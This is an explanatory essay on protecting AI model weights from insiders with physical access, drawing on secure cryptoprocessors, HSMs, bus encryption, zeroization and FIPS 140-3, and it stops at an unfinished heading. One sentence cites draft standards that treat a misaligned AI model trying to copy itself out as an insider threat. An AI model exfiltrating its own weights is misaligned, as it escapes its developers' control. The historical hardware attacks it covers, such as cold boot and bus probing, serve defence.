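# Secure cryptoprocessors as a model for protecting AI model weights from insiders with physical access

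## Model weights, accelerators and the people who can reach them

A secure cryptoprocessor is a computer chip in protective packaging that uses secret keys internally and never outputs them in readable form. Banks have relied on such chips for decades, partly because they protect these keys even from the people who own, install and repair the chips. AI companies need to protect the weights of their models, the long lists of numbers that training produces, which are held in data centres on hardware that many people can touch. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommended in its report on securing model weights the development of an AI version of the hardware security module, a device built around one or more secure cryptoprocessors. How well this approach would work for weights depends largely on where they travel inside a server and who can access them there.

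### What weights are, and what it means to freeze them

A large language model consists of an architecture, a fairly short description of what calculations to do in what order, and weights, the numbers those calculations use. Engineers write the architecture but not the weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over huge quantities of text, until the model's outputs are good. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

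Anyone who copies a model's finished weights avoids the cost of training, data collection and research. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. RAND put the price of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. These prices are from 2024 and the models have changed since, but making a model costs so much more than running a stolen one that the exact figures hardly matter.

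A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. A bank can revoke a stolen cryptographic key and issue another, so that the old one opens nothing new, but the owner of stolen weights has no way to stop them working. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the new holder can also strip out the developer's safety training. By 2024 RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

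RAND assumes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes them slow to send over a network and easier to detect in transit. Their size gives much less protection against someone in the room, since a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket.

During training, the weights change at every step, and thousands of chips have to compute new values, exchange them and save them to disk. After training, the weights are frozen, and inference only reads them. The user's text, the reply and the intermediate results do change during inference. The intermediate results include the KV cache, a store of values computed from the conversation so far.

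Frozen weights are easier to protect because a machine that only runs a finished model never needs to send them back out. RAND similarly observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying. This applies better to servers that answer customers than to research machines, because researchers who study or retrain the model need closer access.

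### From the disk to the compute cores

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, or plaintext, into data that looks random, or ciphertext. Anyone who has the key can reverse the process, and with a modern cipher nobody else can. As long as a terabyte of weights stays encrypted, only the key has to be hidden, and a typical key is 32 bytes long, about thirty billion times smaller than the weights. In practice, some component between the disk and the circuits that multiply numbers has to decrypt the weights when the model runs, because those circuits need plaintext. Methods for computing directly on ciphertext exist, but they are far slower.

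*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US standards agency NIST, describes the hardware of a typical AI data centre. There, the weights start as files in a large shared storage system, and a server may keep a copy on its local disk. Both copies can be encrypted, and RAND asks for best-effort encryption of weights even at its lowest security level. The server's main processor, the CPU, reads the file into its memory, which usually consists of modules that plug into the motherboard. In an ordinary server, the CPU then decrypts the file, leaving plaintext weights in modules that a person can pull out by hand.

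From there the weights cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and add-on hardware, to an accelerator. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). It stores the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as its processor. Nobody can unplug HBM the way they can unplug a CPU's memory, but it is still a separate piece of silicon, and data pass between it and the processor over wiring inside the package.

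The compute cores, the circuits that do the arithmetic, can hold only a small part of a large model at a time. Guo and Tomlinson note that an accelerator must often load the model's parameters again for each output token. The weights therefore move from HBM to the processor repeatedly for as long as the model is answering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily defended AI data centres, treats both the cores and the accelerator's memory as places where data exist unencrypted during computation.

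A model of several terabytes does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so operators split it across many. Links such as NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks. During inference, these connections mostly carry intermediate results, because each accelerator keeps its own share of the weights. Weights can also cross them when the system loads or moves a model.

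The motherboard also carries a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, change its start-up settings and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. Although the controller has no part in running the model, Guo and Tomlinson list it among the security risks because researchers have found ways to get from it into the host machine.

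### Who can touch the hardware

An insider with physical access is someone whose job or contract puts them within reach of these parts. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insiders can get near a machine while it holds the weights, some can spend days alone with a machine that holds none, and a few have both kinds of access.

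Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, so technicians are regularly at the racks replacing accelerators, drives and cables. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that these technicians are often short-term local contractors, who could plant a listening device or replace an ordinary component with one that sends data elsewhere. They add that more than 90 percent of public data centres rent racks to several companies, so a competitor's staff may have a legitimate reason to be on the floor. They warn of the opportunity this access creates but cite no case of weights lost this way.

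Limited time and the risk of detection constrain a technician. A visit lasts minutes or perhaps hours, cameras and access logs record it, and the work order is for a particular machine. But the visits repeat, and the machines in the rack are running with weights loaded. Cleaners and air-conditioning engineers have similar but more limited access. RAND mentions attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

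A cloud operator controls the host, meaning the CPU, its operating system and the software that divides a server among customers. When an AI company rents servers, the operator's administrators can inspect the host's memory (unless special hardware prevents it), change firmware and restart machines, all remotely and at any time during the contract. The operator also employs the technicians and owns the cameras that watch them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy for their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the data centre from malicious code that tenants might bring in. The threat may come from a single rogue administrator or, more seriously, from the operator itself, acting against its customers by choice or because a government has told it to.

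Repair and logistics workers handle hardware in a warehouse, a lorry or a workshop, where they may be alone with it for days, but the weights are usually absent. A new server has never held any, and both CPU memory and HBM lose their contents soon after the power goes off. RAND lists an exception, the cold boot attack, in which an attacker freezes memory chips to preserve their contents. A dishonest repair worker is most likely to find weights on a drive that nobody wiped, and RAND describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk opening for attackers. A dishonest logistics worker can instead alter the hardware before the weights arrive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes cables, cooling and power systems among the parts an attacker might tamper with before installation. An altered part stays in the rack as long as the server does, which could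 be years, and the attacker doesn't need access to it again.

A customer that hosts a developer's model on its own site has the most access. RAND counts on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the settings in which developers need to protect weights. The customer controls the building and hires the guards. It can open a running machine with the weights loaded, take as long as it likes, and buy identical machines to practise on. It is an insider only in a loose sense, since the developer never employed it. This is the hardest case, and also the closest to the traditional use of secure cryptoprocessors, such as the chip in a bank card, which must keep its key secret from the person who carries the card.

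### How strong an attacker to plan for

A description of an attacker covers resources as well as access. RAND sorts operations by their resources into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely thwart an OC3 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research ideas, still uses both scales, which it reproduces from the 2024 report.

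| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
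| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The people, time and money listed in the OC3 row are the syndicate's. An insider acting alone has much less of all three but makes up for it with access. RAND groups the two because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2, one level down, makes no provision for insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

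RAND also words its description of the highest level, SL5, more cautiously. It describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Her estimate is a year and a half old, so the companies may have advanced since then.

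These scales rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Their views on physical access also varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scales are best treated as a shared vocabulary, with numbers accurate to perhaps an order of magnitude.

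Thiergart and colleagues take their adversary from the bottom row of the table. They plan for operations comparable to those of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. They mainly have in mind an AI company close to fully automating its own research, at which point rival states would have strong reasons to want the weights. Their list of attack routes includes insiders and physical intrusion. They also count a misaligned AI model, which might try to copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

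RAND defines its attacker categories cumulatively, so besides its own technical attacks, an OC5 operation can do everything an insider can, usually by recruiting one. The recruit may never learn who is really paying. RAND cites press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz.

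## How a secure cryptoprocessor keeps secrets off the bus

A technician with a legitimate reason to open a machine can also attach a probe to the wires between its chips. A shared set of these wires, called a bus, carries instructions and data between the processor, memory and any add-on cards. In an ordinary computer, this traffic is unencrypted. Smith, Palmer and Weingart (1998), in *Using a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, warned that an attacker needs little time to connect test equipment to a circuit board and record keys as they travel from main memory to an encryption chip. Even if the cipher is sound, the key leaks because the machine sends it over exposed wiring to the chip that uses it.

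A secure cryptoprocessor avoids this by decrypting and using secrets inside the same protective package that stores them. The device either receives its keys under controlled conditions, for instance at the factory, or generates them itself. The package is the security boundary, and plaintext secrets may exist only inside it. The device also has to erase its secrets when someone tries to break in, because otherwise a patient attacker could open the package and probe the wires inside.

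### Similar devices

An ordinary encryption chip has no such boundary. In 1977 Richard Enison described a "Hard Node", a small computer attached to a larger host that stored its programs in encrypted form. The Hard Node decrypted the program the user wanted and put the plaintext into the host's main memory, where the host ran it. Robert Best's 1981 patent, *Crypto microprocessor for executing enciphered programs*, pointed out that this hid the program from other programs, but not from people who could reach the memory's wiring. The Hard Node is adequate in a locked room if the owner trusts everyone who enters, and a server that decrypts model weights into its CPU's memory needs the same conditions.

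A smartcard, such as a bank card, is the smallest and most common secure cryptoprocessor. Smith, Palmer and Weingart described the typical card of 1998 as having an 8-bit processor, 512 bytes of working memory and a 9,600-bit-per-second connection. It also had no power source of its own, so it could not erase anything while an attacker had it unplugged.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, usually soldered to a PC's motherboard, that stores keys and helps check that the PC has started with the expected software. Its own keys stay inside the chip, but when a TPM protects an encrypted disk, it commonly releases the disk key to the operating system, which keeps the key in ordinary memory while the machine runs. A TPM used this way offers little protection against someone who can access that memory.

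A hardware security module (HSM), the kind of device that RAND wants adapted for AI, stores keys and uses them on behalf of other machines. It can be a card or a separate box. Mohamed Atalla invented the HSM in 1972 to protect bank customers' PINs, and *Hardware Security Modules* (2010), a handbook chapter, still names finance as probably the main commercial reason to make them. A bank's computer can pass an encrypted PIN to the HSM, which decrypts it, checks it and returns only yes or no. One purpose is to keep PINs, and the keys that protect them, away from the bank's own programmers.

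*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces secure cryptoprocessors back to the military and describes them as becoming the standard way to enforce rules about how data may be used. The owner of a hardware security module (HSM) can have it use a key, but only in the ways its software allows.

### Running an encrypted program

In the 1970s, anyone who bought a program could copy it and run it on another computer with the same kind of processor. To stop this piracy, Best described a chip in *Microprocessor for executing enciphered programs* (1979) that decrypts and executes a program one instruction at a time. If every chip has its own cipher, a copied program is useless without the chip it came with.

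The 1981 patent describes several versions. In one of them, an operation goes like this:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer encrypts the program and writes it to an ordinary memory chip. It loads the key into a register inside the processor and then disconnects the loading wires. No external pin of the processor gives access to the key afterwards.
2. To fetch the next part of the program, the processor sends an address over the bus. The memory returns the 64-bit block of ciphertext stored there.
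3. A circuit inside the processor combines the key with the block's address and uses the result to decrypt the block. The plaintext instructions go into a short queue on the chip.
4. The processor executes the instructions from the queue. The internal wires that carry them have no open connection to the outside during this step.
5. Results leave the chip. Output meant for the user can go out in plaintext, while half-finished data that the chip needs to store elsewhere goes out encrypted.

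The chip can also block the program from reading its own instructions as data, so that a pirate can't make the program print itself out. Only a few instructions exist in plaintext at any moment, however long the program is, and the memory chip that holds the rest needs no protection against reading.

Someone who probes the bus records ciphertext, permitted output and addresses. The addresses still show which parts of memory the program visits and in what order. Some later designs encrypted the addresses too.

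Best's protection does not depend on who owns the computer, although his adversary was a pirate, who would normally own it. His European patent, *Microprocessor for executing enciphered programs* (1983), describes the aim as keeping the program from people with access to the computer's wiring, including those who repair the machine or stock its spare parts. An employer can't keep them out by locking the cabinet, because they need to open it to do their jobs. Smith and colleagues made the same point about dishonest employees, and considered contractors and temporary staff a greater threat because they are usually vetted less and have less to lose.

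Bus encryption means encrypting everything that passes between the processor and the chips outside its boundary. A technician can still measure voltages, replace a faulty memory chip or swap a whole board, but can't learn what the data mean by doing so. The employer no longer has to trust the technician with the secret, although it still has to trust whoever loaded the key.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

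In *Added Redundancy Explicit Authentication at the Block Level for Parallelized Encryption*, Elbaz, Torres and Sassatelli (2007) call the connection between a processor and its external memory one of the weakest points of a computer, because an attacker can inject data there as well as read it. A complete bus protection scheme must provide secrecy, integrity and freshness.

Suppose an electronic wallet keeps its balance in external memory. Encryption provides secrecy, so someone who reads the bus can't learn the balance. Integrity means that the processor detects and rejects altered data. Without this check, an attacker could overwrite the encrypted balance with random bits and give the wallet a random balance, which may well be larger than the real one. Freshness means that the processor also rejects data that were once valid but are now out of date. Without it, an attacker could record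 the encrypted balance when the wallet is full, spend the money and then put the old ciphertext back. An integrity check on the block alone would pass because the old ciphertext is genuine.

The processor usually protects integrity with a message authentication code (MAC), a short code it computes from the data and a secret key. It stores the code next to the data and recomputes it at every read. An attacker who changes the data can't produce the matching code without the key. The calculation should also include the block's address, or an attacker could move a valid block elsewhere in memory undetected.

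Freshness takes more work to guarantee, because the processor has to store something inside the boundary about the current state of the memory outside it. One method is a hash tree. The processor computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each block, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one is left, which it keeps on the chip. Replacing any block with an older version would change this last hash. A gigabyte of memory contains about 16 million blocks of 64 bytes, so a tree built from pairs has 24 levels, and each write to a block changes a hash at every level. Practical designs use wider trees and keep recently checked parts on the chip, but they still add memory traffic. Data that never change don't need most of this work, because there is no older version to put back.

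Best's 1981 patent includes a partial defense against tampering. With a good 64-bit block cipher, changing one bit of the ciphertext turns the whole decrypted block into gibberish, so a pirate can't make a small, useful change to an instruction. The patent also adds a "disabling instruction" that erases the key when the processor executes it, and assumes that gibberish will often contain this instruction by chance. The actual odds depend on the instruction set. If one byte value in 256 were the disabling instruction, a garbled eight-byte block would contain it only about 3 percent of the time, though a pirate who garbled a hundred blocks would have a 96 percent chance of producing it at least once. This trap doesn't protect data, because a garbled number looks like any other number. The patent suggests parity bits, a simple error check, as another test. Making the key depend on the block's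 address protects against moving blocks around, but not against putting an old block back in its original place.

The patent also mentions decrypting single bytes instead of larger blocks, which is faster and simpler. The DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor microcontroller used in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment, worked byte by byte. It encrypted both the data and the addresses that passed between it and its external memory, and its key never left the chip. People in the field considered it highly secure.

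In 1998 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn published an attack that completely defeated this protection. Using simple equipment, he obtained the decrypted contents of the external memory without opening the chip. The DS5002FP had no integrity check, so it decrypted and acted on whatever arrived over the bus, including data from an attacker. It also encrypted each byte separately, so each location had only 256 possible ciphertexts, few enough to try them all, compared with about 18 billion billion for a 64-bit block.

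Kuhn's result shows that secrecy depends on integrity. A processor that acts on data without checking where they came from can reveal its secrets through its behaviour, even if the key stays inside and nobody breaks the cipher in the ordinary sense. Kuhn needed access to the wires between the processor and its memory, which bus encryption should have made harmless. He also proposed countermeasures, and later designs added integrity checks, though some were incomplete. XOM, an academic processor design from 2000, attached to each block a code that depended on the block's address, but did not prevent replay of old blocks.

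### The IBM 4758

Another solution is to put more of the bus inside the boundary. IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a host computer, held a small computer, including its main memory, in one sealed package. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) traces the card back through two earlier IBM devices, the 4755 and Citadel, to a 1980s project called Abyss, which, like Best's patents, aimed to prevent software piracy. The card reached the market in August 1997. In November 1998 it received the first certificate issued at Level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140-1 standard for cryptographic devices. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) describes the evaluation in detail.

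The first model of the coprocessor described in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) contained a 66 MHz Intel 486, a general-purpose processor of the kind found in PCs a few years earlier. It also had circuits for encryption and random number generation, ordinary working memory, permanent memory (ROM), rewritable flash memory and a small amount of battery-backed memory. These parts exchanged plaintext over an internal bus that the host could not access.

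The battery-backed memory held the most important secrets because the card could erase it almost instantly, whereas any device might lack the power to erase its flash. Application data in flash therefore had to be encrypted, with the key kept in battery-backed memory. An application could store encrypted data on the host's disk in the same way. Bus encryption was still necessary for anything that did not fit inside the card.

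The software had four layers, which the card started in order.

| Layer | Code | Stored in | Who can authorise a routine update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Miniboot 0: basic checks and emergency repair | ROM | Nobody, it is permanent |
| 1 | Miniboot 1: checks and installs all other code | Flash | IBM |
| 2 | Operating system | Flash | The operating system's developer |
| 3 | Application | Flash | The application's developer |

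IBM shipped every card with only the Miniboot layers. Customers installed the other layers themselves, on computers that the designers had to assume were hostile. To update a layer, its developer signed the new code with a private key, and Miniboot 1 checked the signature against the matching public key stored in that layer. An empty layer had no stored key, so for the first installation the owner of the layer below signed a certificate for the new developer's key.

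This gave the lower owner a possible back door, because it could vouch for an impostor. Whenever code was installed this way, Miniboot erased the existing secrets of the layer receiving it and of the layers above. Routine updates carried a related risk because the operating system had full access to the application's secrets. A dishonest employee of the operating system's developer could have sent out an update that copied them. An application's developer could decide in advance whether the application's secrets would always survive an update to the layers below, never survive one, or survive only if the developer had countersigned it.

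A signature shows who wrote the code but doesn't show that the code is sound. Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable software might "behave arbitrarily badly", so they added a hardware lock they called a ratchet. A separate microcontroller stored a number that started at 0 when the card was reset. Each layer raised the number before passing control to the next, and software could lower it only by restarting the whole card. Once the number went above 1, the microcontroller blocked all access to the memory that held Miniboot 1's private key. An attacker who took over the operating system still couldn't read this key or rewrite Miniboot. This limited the damage and made repair possible, but the attacker could still read the application's secrets.

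The host began every exchange with the 4758 by sending it blocks of data, and the application on the card returned the results. The card could also prove its identity. It generated a key pair inside its package at the factory, and IBM signed the public key. The card could then sign a statement about which software it was running, and anyone could verify that statement remotely, a process engineers now call attestation.

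Customers still had to trust IBM. Smith and Weingart suggested that a suspicious customer could buy several cards, cut some open and compare the contents with the published design. This gives only statistical assurance about the cards that remain sealed. The customer could also tell a card to replace its factory keys with new ones after delivery.

The card sometimes let the host see plaintext. For large amounts of data, Dyer and colleagues provided a mode in which the card kept the encryption key but the data stayed in the host's memory. This required some trust in the host and suited customers who mainly wanted to protect data in transit. In that mode, the 4758 did much the same job as an ordinary encryption chip with a well-guarded key. Secrets inside the boundary were also only as safe as the software's commands allowed. In 2001, Cambridge researchers extracted keys through the card's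 normal command interface.

### Why the boundary could be small

Both Best's chip and the 4758 needed only a small protected space. Best's chip kept a key and a short queue of instructions in plaintext, while the program could be as large as the external memory allowed. A bank's HSM may need many thousands of keys, but it does not have to store them all inside. IBM's later 4768, for example, encrypts its working keys under one master key, lets the host store the ciphertext, and decrypts each key inside the card when needed. The number of keys a bank owns therefore has almost no effect on the size of the protected space.

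The card also had little work to do. Checking a PIN or signing a message takes in a little data, requires little arithmetic and returns a short answer, so a 66 MHz processor and a few special circuits could handle it. The sealed package trapped heat, and Dyer and colleagues report that this limited how fast the parts inside could run. Separating the internal and external buses also slowed data transfer. IBM could accept both limits because the card did only the part of each job that needed the secret, and the host, with its faster processor and open case, did the rest.

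## Zeroization: erasing keys when a device is opened

Zeroization means erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. Operators of mechanical cipher machines did it by turning every rotor to a fixed, meaningless setting, often at the end of a session or when an enemy was about to capture the machine. Some machines had a lever that reset all the rotors in one movement. An HSM can also zeroize itself on command, for example when its owner retires it. Because a thief who opens a device won't give that command, a secure cryptoprocessor has to start the erasure itself, quickly and often without mains power.

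### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

ISO/IEC (2015), an international technical specification on physical attacks and defences, covers four tamper-protection properties under separate headings. People often call a device "tamper-proof" when it has only one or two of them.

Tamper resistance makes a device harder to break into, for instance by burying its chips in hard resin. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines tamper-resistant measures as those that put an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. It uses "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat.

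Tamper evidence leaves a trace, such as a torn seal or a cracked coating, but doesn't stop an attacker. It works only if someone inspects the device before the attacker can repair the damage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions Cold War seals that can apparently be defeated. A bank that finds a torn seal on an HSM can still revoke the keys inside, but by the time an AI company finds one on a server, the weights may already have been stolen.

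Tamper detection means a sensor registers an attack while it is happening. Tamper response is what the device then does automatically. Detection alone, like a burglar alarm, helps only if a guard arrives in time. The usual response is zeroization, though a device could also disable or physically destroy its own chip.

An unplugged smartcard has tamper resistance but no tamper response, and a server with a numbered seal across its lid has only tamper evidence. The IBM 4758 combined a hard package with tamper detection and response. The package slows the attacker down, which gives the device time to detect the intrusion and erase its keys.

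### Inside a tamper-responsive module

The manufacturer of a typical module wraps the circuit board in a sheet carrying a mesh of fine conductors, then seals everything in resin. The conductors run back and forth so closely that a drill or probe can't easily pass between them. A circuit monitors the mesh continuously. Petrie and Aarne describe two versions, one that measures the mesh's electrical resistance and one that measures its capacitance, the amount of charge it stores at a given voltage. Cutting one conductor or short-circuiting two of them changes the reading.

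A mesh only detects attacks that disturb it. An attacker might instead cool the module, irradiate it, shine a laser at it or briefly disturb its supply voltage to try to preserve the memory's contents or make the processor malfunction. The module also has sensors for these conditions, including one for how quickly the temperature is changing. If a reading leaves its permitted range, the module treats this as an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out the sensors and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system at one point.

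The sensors have to keep working while the module is in storage or transit, so a battery takes over when the external power stops. The same battery maintains the module's most important key, which is stored, as in the 4758, in a small volatile memory that loses its contents without power. Most failures therefore don't expose the key, because it disappears if the battery runs down or someone disconnects it.

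When a sensor triggers, a simple dedicated circuit disconnects the key memory from its power supply and drains the remaining charge, or overwrites the key, or does both. The circuit doesn't rely on the main processor, because that may be switched off or running software the attacker controls. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing at close to a millisecond.

Erasing the key doesn't alert the owner. For AI accelerators, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal and that the owner investigate any device that misses one. Otherwise, someone might put a compromised device back into service.

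### Why erasing a short key is enough

A module can't overwrite much in a millisecond. A fast drive that writes five gigabytes per second overwrites five megabytes in that time and needs 200 seconds to overwrite a terabyte. But a module can easily overwrite a 32-byte key in a millisecond, and if it has encrypted the terabyte under that key, erasing the key makes all of the data unreadable.

An attacker who tried to guess the 32-byte key would face 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need roughly 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one.

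Erasing the key works regardless of how much data it encrypts or where that data is stored. It makes ciphertext unreadable on the host's disk, on backup tapes and in recordings that an attacker has already made from the bus. It also works for keys encrypted under other keys. For example, erasing the master key of an IBM HSM makes a bank's thousands of working keys useless without the module having to find them.

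Zeroization works only if it erases nearly every bit of every copy of the key. Suppose a faulty circuit wiped only 40 of a key's 256 bits. The attacker would have about a trillion candidates to try, and a computer that tested a billion per second would get through them in 18 minutes.

### When erasure protects the secret

The module has to detect an attacker before they reach the keys, so its mesh must cover the entire package and have gaps smaller than the attacker's tools. Those tools are improving, and O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. Attackers can buy better equipment every year to use against a module whose mesh hasn't changed since it left the factory.

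Petrie and Aarne found little published detail about the defences in the highest-rated products, probably because manufacturers rely partly on keeping their designs secret. They knew of no public break of the current products, but still think nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Although this is a judgement rather than a test result, it is a good reason not to treat the lack of published attacks as proof that these enclosures would withstand an OC5 operation.

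An attacker can also extract keys without triggering the sensors. In 2001, Cambridge researchers extracted keys from IBM's 4758 using its ordinary commands, so the mesh had nothing to detect.

The module must also detect the intrusion and erase the key before the attacker can reach the key memory or disable the erasing circuit. A tool moving at a metre per second advances a millimetre in a millisecond, so a module with a hard layer between the mesh and the memory should have enough time to erase the key. Explosives are much faster, and ISO/IEC's specification covers attacks with shaped charges, which focus an explosion into a narrow jet.

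The memory must then hold nothing readable. Data remanence is the survival of data in memory after erasure or loss of power. Engineers had long known that ordinary computer memory keeps its contents briefly without power, but many people who relied on disk encryption assumed it went blank at once. In 2008, Halderman and colleagues published *Lest We Remember*, which introduced the cold boot attack, a way to exploit remanence. They found that memory modules kept their contents for seconds or longer at room temperature, even outside the computer. When they cooled modules to about −50 °C with canned air, fewer than 1 percent of the bits decayed in ten minutes without power. They recovered the keys of several widely used disk encryption products, including BitLocker and FileVault, and wrote that they knew of no simple remedy.

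The team could recover keys even after some bits had changed. Encryption software usually expands a key into a longer table of related values to speed up its work, and the team used this redundancy to correct the errors. An attacker could likewise recover the key from an HSM that erased it but left such a table behind.

The cold boot study concerned laptops and desktop PCs, which don't erase their memory when they lose power. A tamper-responsive module does, but cutting the power is not a reliable way to erase memory that is cold. This is one reason for the temperature sensors, which have to trigger while the memory is still warm enough to lose its contents quickly. Memory cells can also develop a faint lasting imprint if they hold the same value for years. Designers can counter this by regularly inverting the stored bits.

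Finally, erasing the key works only if no plaintext remains elsewhere. Software and storage hardware can both leave copies behind. An operating system may have copied part of its memory to disk to free up space. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, may remove a command to overwrite a key because the compiled program never reads that memory again. Flash drives often write new data to a fresh location and leave the old data in place for a while. Designers therefore try to keep plaintext keys out of general-purpose memory and storage. Plaintext copies of the protected data must be erased too, so a server with readable weights in its GPU memory has terabytes to erase in addition to a 32-byte key.

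### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules. It replaced FIPS 140-2, which had replaced FIPS 140-1, the standard under which IBM's 4758 was certified. NIST's *Transition to FIPS 140-3* explains that the requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which readers have to buy. ISO/IEC (2025) is the third edition of that standard. *Physical Security* (2024), by the chipmaker AMD, summarizes the physical requirements and is free to read. FIPS 140-3's four levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

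| FIPS 140-3 level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Also tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the module's internal workings |
| 3 | Also a strong or hard enclosure, detection and response at removable covers and doors, resistance to probing through openings, and individually identifiable seals |
| 4 | Also detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

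A Level 3 module's response when it is opened should include immediate zeroization of all unprotected secrets, but secrets it has already encrypted can stay. The module must also cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages, either through circuits that react to them or by passing tests showing that they don't compromise security. Level 4 requires the circuits.

The standard requires a Level 3 module to have sensors that trigger an erasure when someone opens a cover or service door. Only Level 4 requires sensors at the walls too, so someone who cuts through the wall of a Level 3 module may face only a hard material. This is the most important difference between the two levels when an attacker, such as a dishonest repair worker, can take a device away and work on it for weeks.

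A chip with security features doesn't satisfy these requirements on its own. AMD offers monitoring and key erasure functions for its processors but leaves the coatings and enclosures to the companies that build products around them.

### Who holds Level 4

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. The situation is now less clear because the US government has retired the certificates issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST had said it would accept them until 21 September 2026 and then move them to a "historical" list. NIST's *Validated Modules* says that federal agencies should not put historical modules into new systems but may still buy them for old ones. NIST has not revoked these certificates, and the change in status does not make a module easier to open.

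NIST's *Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410* and *Certificate #4079* (2021) record Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 for IBM's 4767, 4768 and 4769 cards. All three certificates are now historical. IBM's newer card, the 4770, also reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for one version of the 4770, gave 21 September 2026 as its sunset date. The card's security policy, reproduced in the certificate archive sec-certs, lists Level 4 for physical security and every other applicable area.

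IBM has submitted the 4770 for validation under the new standard, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows two versions of the card under review as of 30 November 2026. The list also includes the u.trust Anchor CSe from the HSM maker Utimaco, which says it designed its CSe series for Level 4 physical protection. The list doesn't give the level each applicant is seeking. None of the 172 named modules is from Private Machines, but nine more are unnamed, and the list drops modules that have completed the process. A buyer who needs a Level 4 device for a new federal system should check for a current FIPS 140-3 certificate instead of relying on the product's old rating.

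Many HSMs are designed to meet Level 3. Thales TCT (2026) announced in July that its Luna T-Series had achieved Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, and Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* reports the same level for its general-purpose range. An AI company that bought a "FIPS-validated HSM" to protect the keys to its weights could therefore easily get one with no sensors in its walls.

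Certification also leaves out some risks that matter when defending against insiders. NIST notes that the standard has no requirements about a module's supply chain, so a certificate does not guarantee that a particular unit reached the customer unaltered. A certificate also applies only to particular versions of the hardware and software. The 4770's security policy describes fixed configurations and does not cover firmware updates, so an owner who installs an urgent fix may end up with a configuration that the laboratory did not test.

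### Enclosures that generate their own key

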